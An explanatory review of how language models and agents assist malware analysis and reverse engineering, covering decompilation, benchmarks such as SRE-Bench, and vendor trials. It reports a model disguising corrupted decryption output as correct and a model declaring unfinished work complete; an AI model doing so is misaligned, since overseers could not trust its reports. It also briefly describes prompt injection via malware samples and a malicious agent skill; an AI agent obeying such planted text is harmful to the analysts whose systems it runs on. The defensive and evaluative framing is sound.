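# Do language-model tools help malware analysts, reverse engineers and threat-intelligence researchers?

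## How malware is analysed and where language models are used

Malware analysts find out whether a piece of software is malicious, what it does to the machine it runs on, and how to recognise it elsewhere. They work for antivirus companies, for consultancies that clean up after break-ins, and in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's alerts and respond to attacks. They seldom have the source code and usually work from a binary, a compiled program that the processor can run but people cannot easily read. Working out what such a program does is called reverse engineering. Threat-intelligence researchers then use the findings to establish which attacks are related and who may be behind them.

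Analysts now use large language models (LLMs) at every step of malware analysis. These AI systems are trained on large amounts of text and code, and they can answer questions and write text or code. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026), a short guide by the creator of the analysis toolkit REMnux, lists tasks that an analyst can give them, from producing the first findings on a new file to drafting the final report. Security companies say the tools save their analysts a great deal of time, but practitioners disagree about how much time they save and how many errors they make.

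### One file, from alert to intelligence report

Suppose an accountant downloads a Windows program called invoice_viewer.exe and the firm's security software raises an alert. An analyst starts with triage, a quick first judgement of which files or alerts need closer study. She computes the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) and looks it up in collections of known malware. She also extracts any readable text, such as web addresses, and checks which Windows functions the program calls. If the file matches a known malware family, she may stop there. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professional analysts for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*. Most of the analysts studied between 5 and 20 samples a week, and they commonly gave variants of known malware low priority.

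This file matches nothing, so she runs it in a sandbox, an isolated and nearly always virtual machine that logs the files the program writes, the settings it changes, the processes it starts and the servers it contacts. Analysts call this dynamic analysis, as opposed to static analysis, in which they examine the program without running it.

A sandbox log covers only what the program did in that run, and malware authors exploit this. XLoader, a program that steals information and loads other malware, is especially hard to analyse. *Beating XLoader at Speed*, written by Bukhteyev (2025) for the security company Check Point, explains that XLoader looks for signs of a virtual machine and may skip its malicious code if it finds them. It decrypts important functions just before use and encrypts them again shortly afterwards, so a copy of its memory contains both readable and unreadable pieces.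 It also contacts dozens of decoy domains to hide the real command-and-control server, the machine from which the attackers send orders.

Our file is packed, which means that a small outer program holds the real one in encrypted form and decrypts it in memory. Packing is one kind of obfuscation, which makes a program hard to analyse without changing what it does. The analyst can reconstruct the encryption by hand, or run the malware and copy the decrypted program out of memory. One analyst told Yong Wong and colleagues in an interview, "It's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself."

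Once she has the real program, she can read its code. A disassembler translates the bytes into assembly language, with one line for each processor instruction. A decompiler, such as IDA Pro, Ghidra or Binary Ninja, turns the binary into approximate source code, usually resembling C. She looks for the parts that matter, perhaps a routine that collects browser passwords and another that encrypts them before sending. The code may also show that a function never ran in the sandbox because it needed a particular date or a reply from a server, in which case she runs the program again with that condition met.

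Her report describes what the program can do and lists traces that others can use to find it, including hashes, domains and file names. She also writes a detection rule, either a YARA rule to identify files of this family or a Sigma rule to identify suspicious events in system logs. Threat-intelligence colleagues then compare the report with earlier cases. One interviewee described a team that enters attack techniques into a graph database and looks for links showing that seemingly separate incidents belong to one campaign. For example, the team might find a link if invoice_viewer.exe uses the same unusual network protocol as malware from an attack in the spring. Attackers also share and sell code, however, so one match does not prove a common author.

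### What compilation destroys

Reading the code is usually the slowest part of this work, because compiling removes information that would help the reader. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) describes what is lost when a compiler turns source code into a binary. Comments disappear, along with most function and variable names and much of the information about types, such as whether a value is a number, a piece of text or something larger. Loops and conditions become jumps from one address to another, and a customer record with labelled fields becomes arithmetic on memory locations. Compilers also rearrange code for speed, for instance by copying a small function into every place that uses it. A decompiler therefore cannot recover the original source, so it writes a new program from what is left, which is meant to behave the same way.

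An invented but typical function looks like this after decompilation:

```c
void sub_401A30(char *a1, int a2, char a3) {
  int v4;
  for (v4 = 0; v4 < a2; ++v4)
    a1[v4] ^= a3 + v4;
}
```

The name is just the function's address with a prefix, and the decompiler has numbered the variables. An experienced reader sees what is going on within a minute. But a large binary contains hundreds or thousands of such functions, many of them harmless library code, and she does not know in advance which ones matter. An LLM might return the following:

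```c
// Decrypts text in place: XORs each byte with the key plus its position.
void decrypt_string(char *buffer, int length, char key) {
  int i;
  for (i = 0; i < length; ++i)
    buffer[i] ^= key + i;
}
```

The computation is the same, but anyone with some programming experience can now follow it. XOR flips selected bits, and malware authors like it because it takes little code and applying it twice with the same key restores the original data.

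The same five lines encrypt and decrypt, so the new name "decrypt" is a guess, though probably a good one. The function could decrypt text hidden in the malware or encrypt stolen passwords before they are sent out. Which it does depends on the code that calls it, and the model may not have seen that code. A colleague who later skims the list of function names will take the guess for a finding. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that the awkward placeholders in conventional decompiler output, such as the type "undefined4" or the variable "uVar1", mark the places where the analysis is incomplete. A fluent rewrite removes those marks.

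### A summary, a plugin or an agent

The simplest tools produce a summary from one prompt. Someone pastes decompiled code into a chatbot and asks what it does, or a service such as VirusTotal Code Insight does this automatically for each file it receives. This takes seconds and scales to very large numbers of files. However, the model has only the input it was given, so it cannot retrieve the calling function in the example above.

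A plugin lets an analyst use a language model inside the decompiler. The analyst picks a function, asks the model for help with it and decides what to keep from the answer. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, surveyed reverse engineers who had used LLMs and identified six such uses: summarising a function, recognising a well-known algorithm, renaming functions, renaming variables, looking for vulnerabilities and explaining library functions.

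An agent is an LLM that runs tools, reads their output and decides its next step in a loop. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. In the experiments in *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a model operates IDA Pro through 61 tools. It can decompile a function, list the places that call it or inspect the program's data, but it cannot run the program. Bukhteyev connected the model to a debugger and a virtual machine as well, so the agent could stop the malware at a chosen instruction and copy out an encryption key as soon as it appeared in memory.

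Zeltser's *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer* describes one session. The agent ran 16 triage tools on a fake browser installer, then ran the installer in an emulator, which imitates a Windows machine closely enough to trace the program's first steps. It identified the software that had produced the installer, looked up that software's file format on the web and wrote a program to read it. When decompression failed, the agent used the archive's header to get the names and sizes of the files inside.

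An agent that chooses its own queries can miss important parts of a program, such as a constant that would have led it to the decryption routine. For this reason the security company SentinelOne, in *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, preferred fixed scripts that extract all functions, text and cross-references at once and pass them to the model. However, a large program may not fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at one time.

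Using an agent also raises a safety problem, because the file under study comes from an attacker, who can plant text in it that the agent may mistake for instructions. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, examined the code of existing agents and found that they commonly let the model execute any command it chooses. Zeltser advises keeping the agent inside an isolated lab, allowing only the connections it needs, such as the one to the AI provider, and requiring the analyst's approval before it runs the sample.

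### The disagreement over time and errors

Supporters say language models speed up analysis. XLoader's developers change its encryption so often that a script written for one version may fail on the next. Each major version has to be reverse engineered again, and another may be out by the time that work is done. Bukhteyev argues that a model can cut this work from days to hours by reading the complex functions and writing the decryption scripts. Supporters also argue that models can read files that would otherwise go unread because analysts have too many to get through.

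Sceptics reply that the typical product is a confident, well-organised report that proves wrong when checked. SentinelOne, which uses these models, describes reports in which half the cited functions are wrong and some "capabilities" are unused code from a standard library. In one of its tests, an extraction tool changed the server address "/api/req/res" to "/api/req_res". A model that relies on the tool's output will repeat the wrong address, and a detection rule based on that address will catch nothing. Because the error was in the input, this is not quite hallucination, in which a model confidently describes something that is not there. Bukhteyev's model did hallucinate, sometimes inventing encryption keys that the malware computes only while running.

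Other errors occur because the model lacks the knowledge analysts gain from experience. The programme of Blue Team Con (2026), a security conference, gives the example of GetProcAddress, a Windows function that appears in practically every Windows program and means little by itself. A model without practitioners' guidance may report it as suspicious. Someone who has examined a few hundred binaries will dismiss that report, but a newcomer has no reason to doubt it.

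Much of the dispute is about whether checking an answer takes less work than producing it, which varies from task to task. A decryption script is fairly easy to check, since correct output is readable and wrong output is mostly garbage. Even there, Bukhteyev caught the model applying a further text encoding to corrupted output so that it looked right, and had to forbid this. A claim that a program has no hidden second function is harder to check, because the analyst has to read the program, which is the job she wanted to avoid. Zeltser's rule is to treat an agent's conclusions as hypotheses to verify. Few people on either side would object to that, but they disagree about how much work the tools still save once the verifying is included.

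### How to tell whether the tools help

For tools that judge files or alerts, researchers mostly report three measures. Precision is the share of files or alerts flagged as malicious that really are. Recall is the share of the truly malicious ones that the tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If $p$ is the share of malicious files in the whole stream, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

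$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

A tool's precision, the share of flagged files that are actually malicious, means little unless the mix of files is also reported. A tool with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has 99% precision on a test set where half the files are malicious. If the same tool scans 100,000 files from an ordinary company, of which 100 are malicious, it flags 90 of those and 999 harmless files, so its precision drops to about 8%.

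The evidence is of three kinds. Most of it comes from benchmarks, which give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers. Benchmarks are easy to repeat when a new model appears, but no analyst takes part, so they cannot show whether a model helps anyone work faster or decide better. *SoK* (2026), a review of 246 papers on AI and binaries, describes several more problems specific to this field. Different programs share library code, so the test may include functions that the model saw in training. The model reads a decompiler's output, so its score partly reflects the decompiler. Scores that count matching words can give zero to a correct summary that is worded differently. The test programs are also often unlike malware. The Linux file format accounts for roughly 70% of the formats that the papers report and the Windows format for 19%, and none of the 246 papers has removing obfuscation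 or other code protection as its main task.

Trials that compare people with and without the tool can test whether it helps them, which benchmarks leave open. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so a difference between the groups is hard to attribute to anything else. Basque and colleagues had each participant solve two reverse-engineering puzzles and chose at random which one they solved with an LLM. Such trials can be less realistic than ordinary work (participants in this one could not run the programs), and they take long enough that the model tested may be out of date on publication. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users, not about AI in general. Recruiting participants has also become harder. METR (2026), a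 research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that more and more software developers were declining its trial because they did not want to work without AI. If the tools help those developers most, the trial will understate the benefit.

Records from live use cover large numbers of real analysts and attacks, but the tools are not assigned at random. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, studied organisations that adopted Microsoft Security Copilot, an LLM assistant for security teams, and compared the change in their incident resolution times with the change elsewhere. This removes the effect of differences that stay constant over time, but not of changes that coincide with adoption, such as a company hiring three more analysts in the month it buys the assistant. Bono, Grana and Xu, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge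 that they cannot establish cause. Resolution time also doesn't measure accuracy, so wrongly closing a real attack as harmless counts as a quick resolution.

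## Reverse engineering compiled programs with language models

Basque and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on how language models help people read compiled programs. They surveyed 153 reverse engineers who had used LLMs, 43% of them students. About a third used the models sometimes and another third often or always. A quarter called them highly advantageous, 68% found them occasionally beneficial and 7% found them unhelpful. Respondents praised the models' explanations and variable names, and used the models to write scripts for their tools. They complained about generic explanations and wrong answers that wasted their time, and said the models performed worse on large, obfuscated or heavily mathematical code.

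### Forty-eight people and two programs

The researchers then recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts from the respondents. Each participant worked on one program with an LLM and on the other without. The programs were a server that carries out commands sent over a network and an encrypted file manager, each with 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could read a secret file. Everyone worked in IDA Pro, where the LLM was available through a plugin that the researchers had modelled on existing ones such as Gepetto and Binary Ninja Sidekick. Participants could right-click a function to have the LLM summarise or rename it, and they could also ask questions in a chat box.

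Two researchers graded each write-up from 0 to 8. Seven of the points were for particular discoveries. In the file manager, for instance, a participant earned one point for noticing that any user could read the administrator's files by typing a path that starts with "../admin", another for seeing that the program derived its encryption keys badly, and another for naming the cipher. The eighth point was for a fully correct solution. The main measure combines this score with speed:

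$$\text{understanding rate} = \frac{\text{write-up score}}{\text{minutes spent}}.$$

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it, a rise of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. The experts' rate hardly changed, and with the model, the novices' rate no longer differed significantly from theirs.

That is a large effect for novices, but measuring points per minute can reward giving up early. Someone who quits after ten minutes with 2 points has a rate of 0.2, higher than the 0.13 of someone who solves the whole puzzle in an hour. The data include incomplete solutions, so part of a higher rate may come from stopping early. The lack of a significant difference between groups of 24 also doesn't establish that novices with a model are as good as experts. The safer reading is that novices understood more per minute with the model, while any gain for experts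 was too small for a study of this size to detect.

The experts did work differently with the model, though. The time they spent differed significantly on six functions. Experts with the model were about 2.4 times as fast on the four that implemented standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding and the TEA cipher (the paper's figures vary slightly between passages). On the other two, which were custom code, they were slower by at least 314% on average, and they repeatedly returned to one of them, the function that handles requests. The accuracy of function names shows a similar split. On 13 functions that implemented known algorithms, the model's names were right 85% of the time and people's 66%. On 37 others, the model scored 57% and people 65%, a difference that could easily be chance.

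Three participants who asked the model to find vulnerabilities reported a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets input spill into neighbouring memory) that it had suggested but that did not exist. Each of them spent more than three times the average time on the function in question. People who asked it to find vulnerabilities more often also tended to score lower. But the model did not make errors more common overall, since misunderstandings turned up in 10 write-ups by people with the model and 10 by people without it.

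Perhaps the most useful finding for plugin designers is that participants who wrote more names, comments and types themselves understood more of the program. Those inserted by the model showed no such relationship, even though using the model raised the average total from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Asking the model for a summary and then renaming the function by hand was associated with a higher understanding rate. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces analysts to commit to an idea of what the function does, and that an automatic name lets them skip this step. Another explanation that also fits the data is that people who understand a program have more to write down.

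The same caution applies to their advice on when to ask questions. Nine of the ten participants who performed best with the model asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. This may be a good habit, or it may only reflect that people who understand a function at once have no reason to come back and ask more.

Participants' comments on the plugin fit the mixed results. One expert called the model hit or miss, but said its summaries took little effort to read and were very valuable when right. A novice was impressed that it identified the Base64 and TEA functions almost instantly. However, another expert admitted becoming less careful and missing important details, and a third did not want novices to use it at all, fearing they would work through many programs without understanding them. Participants with more LLM experience asked fewer questions, about 20 per program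 compared with 35, but there was no measurable difference in performance.

### Machine-generated names

In 2025, Yang, Grandel and colleagues had already tested predicted variable names and types in isolation in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*. The predictions came from DIRTY, a specialised model rather than a general-purpose LLM. Forty people, 30 of them students, answered eight questions about four short functions. For each function, they were randomly shown either plain decompiler output or output with DIRTY's names and types.

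The names did not significantly affect correctness or speed, but people clearly preferred them to the decompiler's placeholders. The types were less popular, and people who rated them as more helpful tended to answer slightly worse.

In one example, a function walks through a tree of data and calls another function at each step. DIRTY generated sensible names for its arguments but swapped two of them, so the argument named "cmp", for "compare", was not the comparison function. Nearly everyone who saw the plain output matched the arguments correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got them wrong, typically explaining that they had relied on the names. Those who saw DIRTY's version and still answered correctly had looked at how the code used each argument and noticed that the names did not fit.

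Researchers normally score such tools by how closely the generated names resemble the original programmer's. Yang and colleagues also found that these scores did not predict how well people understood the code. Some of the scores, like the word-matching scores for summaries, treat "size" and "length" as completely different. More seriously, a name can be close to the original but assigned to the wrong variable. Papers that report better name recovery have therefore not yet shown that their tool helps a reader.

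### Agents that work alone

Both studies gave people tools that are fairly weak by current standards. Participants in the study by Basque and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that generation on programs without obfuscation. They had no agent like Bukhteyev's that could run and debug the programs. No comparable trial has given such an agent to some analysts and not others, so the evidence on agents is about what they achieve by themselves.

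In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied where agents get stuck. They ran nine models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 puzzles from hacking competitions, where the solver must extract a hidden text, the flag, from a program. They used simple rules to identify the mechanical steps, such as running a disassembler or submitting the flag, and a separate LLM to judge whether the agent had understood the code. This LLM was not told whether the run had succeeded, and it agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 judgements.

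On the harder of the two puzzle collections, agents worked out the program's branching logic in 54% of both successful and failed runs. But they recognised the central algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones, and worked out what conditions a correct input must meet in 49% and 19% respectively. Successful agents then wrote a script that solved the puzzle, while failing ones tended to reread the same code. So agents failed mostly because they did not understand the program, and seldom because they could not operate the tools.

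Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence, not resources, because raising the spending limit from $3 to $5 per puzzle turned only 14% of Opus 4.7's failures and 10% of GPT-5's into successes. That is a narrow range to base such a conclusion on, and results on larger programs, described below, suggest the opposite. The puzzles are also public, and Opus 4.7 must have remembered some of the answers, because it produced the complete flag for 7% of the easier collection when given only the puzzle's description and not the program.

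*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a benchmark that no model can have seen in training. The team, which includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs averaging about 16,900 lines each. The programs include network protocols, games, file compressors, device firmware and imitation malware. The team compiled them in different ways to get 262 binaries, 128 of which have extra protection against analysis. Each binary has six tasks, and an agent must complete all six to fully solve it.

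A side experiment suggests that a program's size and whether its code is public both affect how well models can reverse engineer it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all eight builds of a small private compressor of about 1,100 lines, for less than $2 a build. They also solved all eight builds of a well-known public compressor in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines. On the full-size private compressor, Sol solved seven of eight builds and GPT-5.5 solved three, at 10 to 30 times the cost.

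### Reading the SRE-Bench scores

In the first published run, in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did best of five models, fully solving 31.5% of the binaries it was graded on, according to a summary by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. Spence and colleagues later added more models under the same conditions: a standard agent program, the models' public safeguards switched on, and a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. OpenAI and Anthropic models were also tested separately with the companies' own agent software, without safeguards or spending limits, and with four attempts at each binary. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, gives the results for the company's two models. The table shows the percentage of binaries fully solved.

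| Model | Standard run, with safeguards and limits | Unrestricted run, first attempt | Unrestricted run, any of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3 (149 of 181 graded) | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | 82.1 | 98.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 (80 of 254 graded) | 55.9 | 68.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9 (60 of 223 graded) | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5 (32 of 256 graded) | not run | not run |

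Scores are comparable only within a column. Sol scored 31.5% in one run and 55.9% in the other. In the unrestricted run, its score also depended heavily on how long it could reason, rising from 5.8% at the medium setting to 55.8% at the maximum. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless lists 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra beside 12.5% for Claude Opus 5, which matches the standard run. The gap between those two models is probably large, but these figures are not enough to determine its size.

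Even within the standard run, the models were graded on different numbers of binaries. GPT-6 Astra was graded on only 181, mainly because it refused many of the others, and those 181 include none of the 64 game binaries. Games were its weakest category in the unrestricted run, so its 82.3% leaves out the binaries it would probably have done worst on. Counting every ungraded binary as a failure lowers its score to 57%, still well ahead of Sol's 31%.

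Sol's improvement with more reasoning also suggests that lack of competence alone doesn't explain why agents fail. An average attempt by Sol in the standard run cost $42.50, far above the $3 to $5 that Benkraouda and colleagues allowed. Their agents might well have got further with more reasoning. Spending more doesn't guarantee success, though. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, cost $26.60 per binary and fully solved none.

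The protected binaries are the closest to what malware analysts face. Malware often checks for a debugger and quits if it finds one, and an analyst can defeat this by changing a single instruction. The SRE-Bench protections have no single check to remove, because they use the result of the check to calculate a decryption key. If a debugger is present, the key is wrong and the code decrypts to nonsense. Most of the protected binaries also decrypt their code piece by piece, as XLoader does.

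In the standard run, this protection cut Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 tasks out of 6 on otherwise identical builds. Claude Fable 5.1's average fell from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10, although each completed task cost about one and a half times as much on protected binaries. An analyst who tried an agent on packed malware in the summer of 2026 and gave up may therefore have reached a conclusion that was correct then but out of date a few weeks later.

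DAPLab noted that compiler optimisation, which makes code much harder for people to read, barely affected the agents, and took this as a sign that they match patterns rather than understand code. Removing function and variable names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71%, as would be expected if they relied on those names. But Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost only 10 to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, lost almost nothing, so it does not seem to depend on names.

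For the malware programs, the agent has to write a cleanup tool. The harmless imitation malware simulates six kinds of behaviour, including file encryption, cryptocurrency mining and spreading to other machines. A tool earns a point for each kind only if it removes the traces, stops the behaviour from coming back and leaves unrelated files alone. If it alters anything that existed before the infection, it scores zero. In the standard run, GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 points out of 6, Sol averaged 2.06 and Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19. The public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), counts unfinished runs as failures. On it, Sol fully solved 8% of the malware binaries and 66% of the network protocols.

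Some of this difficulty comes from the instructions. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how they graded the cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5's overall first-attempt score rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. A low malware score can therefore mean that the model misjudged how much care the task required, rather than that it failed to read the code, though such a misjudgement is still a real failing in an incident responder.

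### Knowing which answer is right

GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% is the share of binaries for which at least one of four attempts was correct. For 69 of the 262 binaries, some of its attempts were fully correct and others were not. An analyst with four different reports on the same file would not have the benchmark's private grader to identify the correct ones. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model can pick out its own correct answer, so the first-attempt score is the better guide to ordinary use.

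Progress has been fast on tasks where a computer can check the result. 404 Media reported in October 2026, in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids*, also from October, that the task suits agents because software can automatically compare the rebuilt program with the original game. An agent can try thousands of variations overnight and keep those that bring the program closer to a match.

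A malware analyst also has the original binary, but she rarely wants a working copy of it. She wants to know what the program steals, where it sends the data and whether it does anything else under conditions that have not yet occurred. She has no reference answer to compare with the agent's. Even source code that compiles to exactly the right bytes can contain misleading names. She can still check a decryption script by its output. The grader can check the cleanup tasks in SRE-Bench only because it recorded the machine's state before the infection, and after a real break-in there may be no such record.

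## Judging suspicious files and alerts

Often an analyst only needs to know whether a file is malicious. This question has no reference answer either, and much of the evidence is ambiguous because many harmless programs also resist reverse engineering, run in the background and connect to a server. There are also far too many files for people to read. VirusTotal, a Google service that scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus engines, receives over two million a day.

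### One prompt per file

VirusTotal's Code Insight uses Google's Gemini model to read suspicious files. It started in 2023 with short scripts, then added documents, browser extensions and finally compiled programs. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) explain in *Reversing at Scale* that a binary's full decompiled code is often too long for the model's context window and takes too long to produce at VirusTotal's volume. The system therefore extracts the program's entry points, its imported and exported functions, relevant text and summaries of selected functions. Gemini receives this material in a single prompt and returns a short description and a verdict.

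On 18 October 2025, the team ran Code Insight on all 9,981 Mac and iPhone binaries that reached VirusTotal for the first time that day. The team gave Gemini no information about where a file came from or what the antivirus engines had found. Code Insight flagged 164 files, and at least one antivirus engine flagged 67. The team then reviewed disagreements by hand. About half of the 67 files that the engines flagged were not malware. Thirty were false alarms from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft confirmed and corrected within two weeks. Another three came from an unofficial app market, and the engine ClamAV flags such programs as a matter of policy even if they do nothing harmful.

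The files that only Code Insight flagged are harder to interpret. If it cleared 33 of the 67, it agreed with the engines on at most 34 and flagged at least 130 others alone. Quintero and colleagues report "nearly 100" such files and do not explain the difference. Many of these files were adware, licence-key generators or game cheats, which some companies would want to block and others would not. A few were clearly malware. One Mac program downloaded and ran a script, then sent data from the machine to the attackers. No engine flagged it on the first day, but eleven had by 28 October. An iPhone add-on that unlocked paid features of Adobe Lightroom also showed a fake login window to steal Adobe passwords, and no engine had flagged it by 3 November.

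Code Insight also flagged part of Hopper, a legitimate decompiler. The flagged component was an MCP server, which lets language models use Hopper. Code Insight correctly described it as keeping a connection open and accepting commands, as a backdoor would, but could not identify its purpose from the file alone. The team does not report how many of the 164 files were malicious, or any review of the roughly 9,800 that neither side flagged, so nobody can calculate precision or recall.

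Code Insight now analyzes "skills", add-on packages that tell AI agents how to do a task. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) describes a skill called Yahoo Finance that contained almost no code and was not flagged by any antivirus engine. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. A language model has an advantage here because the malicious part is ordinary prose. VirusTotal has also added AI engines from other companies as second opinions.

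### Gemini from demonstration to agent

Google also published no error rates with its first demonstrations. In *Scaling Up Malware Analysis with Gemini 1.5 Flash*, Quintero, Berry and colleagues (2024) ran the model on 1,000 Windows programs. It took under 13 seconds per file on average, not counting unpacking and decompilation, and identified a keylogger that every antivirus engine had missed. When unpacking failed, it could describe only the packer. In *Exploring GenAI in Cybersecurity* (2024), the antivirus company G DATA tried Gemini on a password stealer. It said the result gave the analyst a head start, and that the main difficulties were large programs and packed files.

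Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes the 2026 version, in which agents choose how to examine a file and combine the code with sandbox results and Google's records of earlier attacks. For instance, if a Windows program is just a wrapper around a script, the agent extracts the script and reads it.

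Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, who work for Google, present four cases. In three of them, Google's records or public reports already covered the malware, so the agent may have looked up much of the answer. That is fine for an analyst who wants to identify a file, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on new malware. Zeltser advises hiding earlier reports from an agent because it may reuse their conclusions. Only the first case, a Linux program, was new to Google's database. The agent called it malicious, as Google's private scan had already done, and suggested how to contain it.

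### When malware is rare

Microsoft has published error rates for Project Ire, a prototype agent announced in 2025. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the agent identifies a file's type and structure and maps the possible paths through the program. The model then examines functions one at a time with decompilers and other tools, and records each finding in an evidence log. Before giving a verdict, the agent can call a validator that checks its report's claims against this log and statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. In one report, the validator caught an unsupported claim that a function was meant to obstruct debugging.

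Project Ire had 98% precision and 83% recall on a public collection of Windows drivers. A harder test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were waiting for an expert. Precision was 89% on these files, but recall fell to 26%, and the false-positive rate was 4%.

The 89% precision depends on how many of the test files were malicious. Microsoft's three figures are consistent only if that share was between 50% and 60%, far higher than in an ordinary stream of files. If 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, Project Ire's rates from the harder test would produce 26 correct flags and 396 false ones, a precision of 6%. Its precision in practice should be higher, because ordinary harmless files are probably easier to clear than files that every other tool failed to classify. But with the same mix of files, even a tool with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive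 rate would have a precision of only 48%.

The same figures imply that roughly half of the files Project Ire left unflagged were malicious. Its alarms in that queue were reliable enough to act on, but an expert would still have had to examine all the other files. Microsoft plans to use the agent inside Defender, its security software.

### Benchmarks and newer models

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tools or analysts. The team, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, ran Windows malware in a sandbox and wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about the logs. Questions can have several correct options, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and no others. The models got 23 to 34% right, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. Cyber Security News reported 15 to 28%, which was the range before the team corrected a bug that Microsoft researchers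 had found. On 588 questions about threat-intelligence reports, the models scored 43 to 53%.

These scores understate the models' ability, because a model that finds three of four correct options gets no credit. In these tests, which the team finished before GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out, models that reason at length before answering did not do much better than the others. That finding may no longer hold, because GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on SRE-Bench when it reasoned longer.

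Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reproduces a mid-2026 test by SentinelLABS, the research group of SentinelOne. The sample was fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that alters engineering software used to model nuclear weapons. On the surface it looks like a rootkit, which is malware that hides deep in the operating system. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three other models identified it only as a rootkit, a mistake most human reverse engineers had also made at first. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants, a less experienced person could do in 8 to 10 hours what had been three weeks of expert work. SentinelLABS already knew what fast16 did by then, which may have made the models easier to direct.

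GPT-5.6 Sol later completed all eight stages of the investigation in each of three runs, but it still made serious mistakes. In one run, it proposed that fast16 was a harmless compatibility component because some of fast16's patching rules also matched two unrelated programs. It then checked whether those matches formed a meaningful set of changes, found that they did not, and withdrew the idea. It also declared work finished that still had significant problems. SentinelLABS concludes that experts must supervise such a model but can get much more done with it.

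A model that succeeds on one file over many hours may still fail to find an attack in a mass of records. TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense Out-of-the-Box* (2026) reports that no model passed a test of detecting chains of attack techniques, and that Claude Opus 4.6 found 46% of the evidence on average. Simbian sells software for SOCs and benefits if models look inadequate by themselves. Its April test predates Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

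### The Security Copilot trials

Analysts in a SOC mostly handle alerts, and the best evidence on whether LLMs help them comes from Microsoft's trials of its own Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) had 147 security professionals investigate a simulated ransomware attack and an email fraud. They randomly chose who could use Copilot, and the control group had the same Microsoft security software without it. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, then wrote a summary. The researchers ran the same kind of trial with 149 novices.

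| Average score | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions (out of 15) | 9.07 | 9.74 | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Script analysis questions only (out of 5) | 3.54 | 3.97 | 2.87 | 3.84 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 4.67 | 6.95 | 5.89 | 10.61 |

Professionals with Copilot were 7% more accurate and 22% faster than the control group. The speed figure is an estimate of how much longer the control group would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from writing summaries. On script analysis, the task closest to malware analysis, the detailed results show a 10% time saving, which could be due to chance. Copilot users were 26% slower on the response questions, perhaps because this was the shortest task and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

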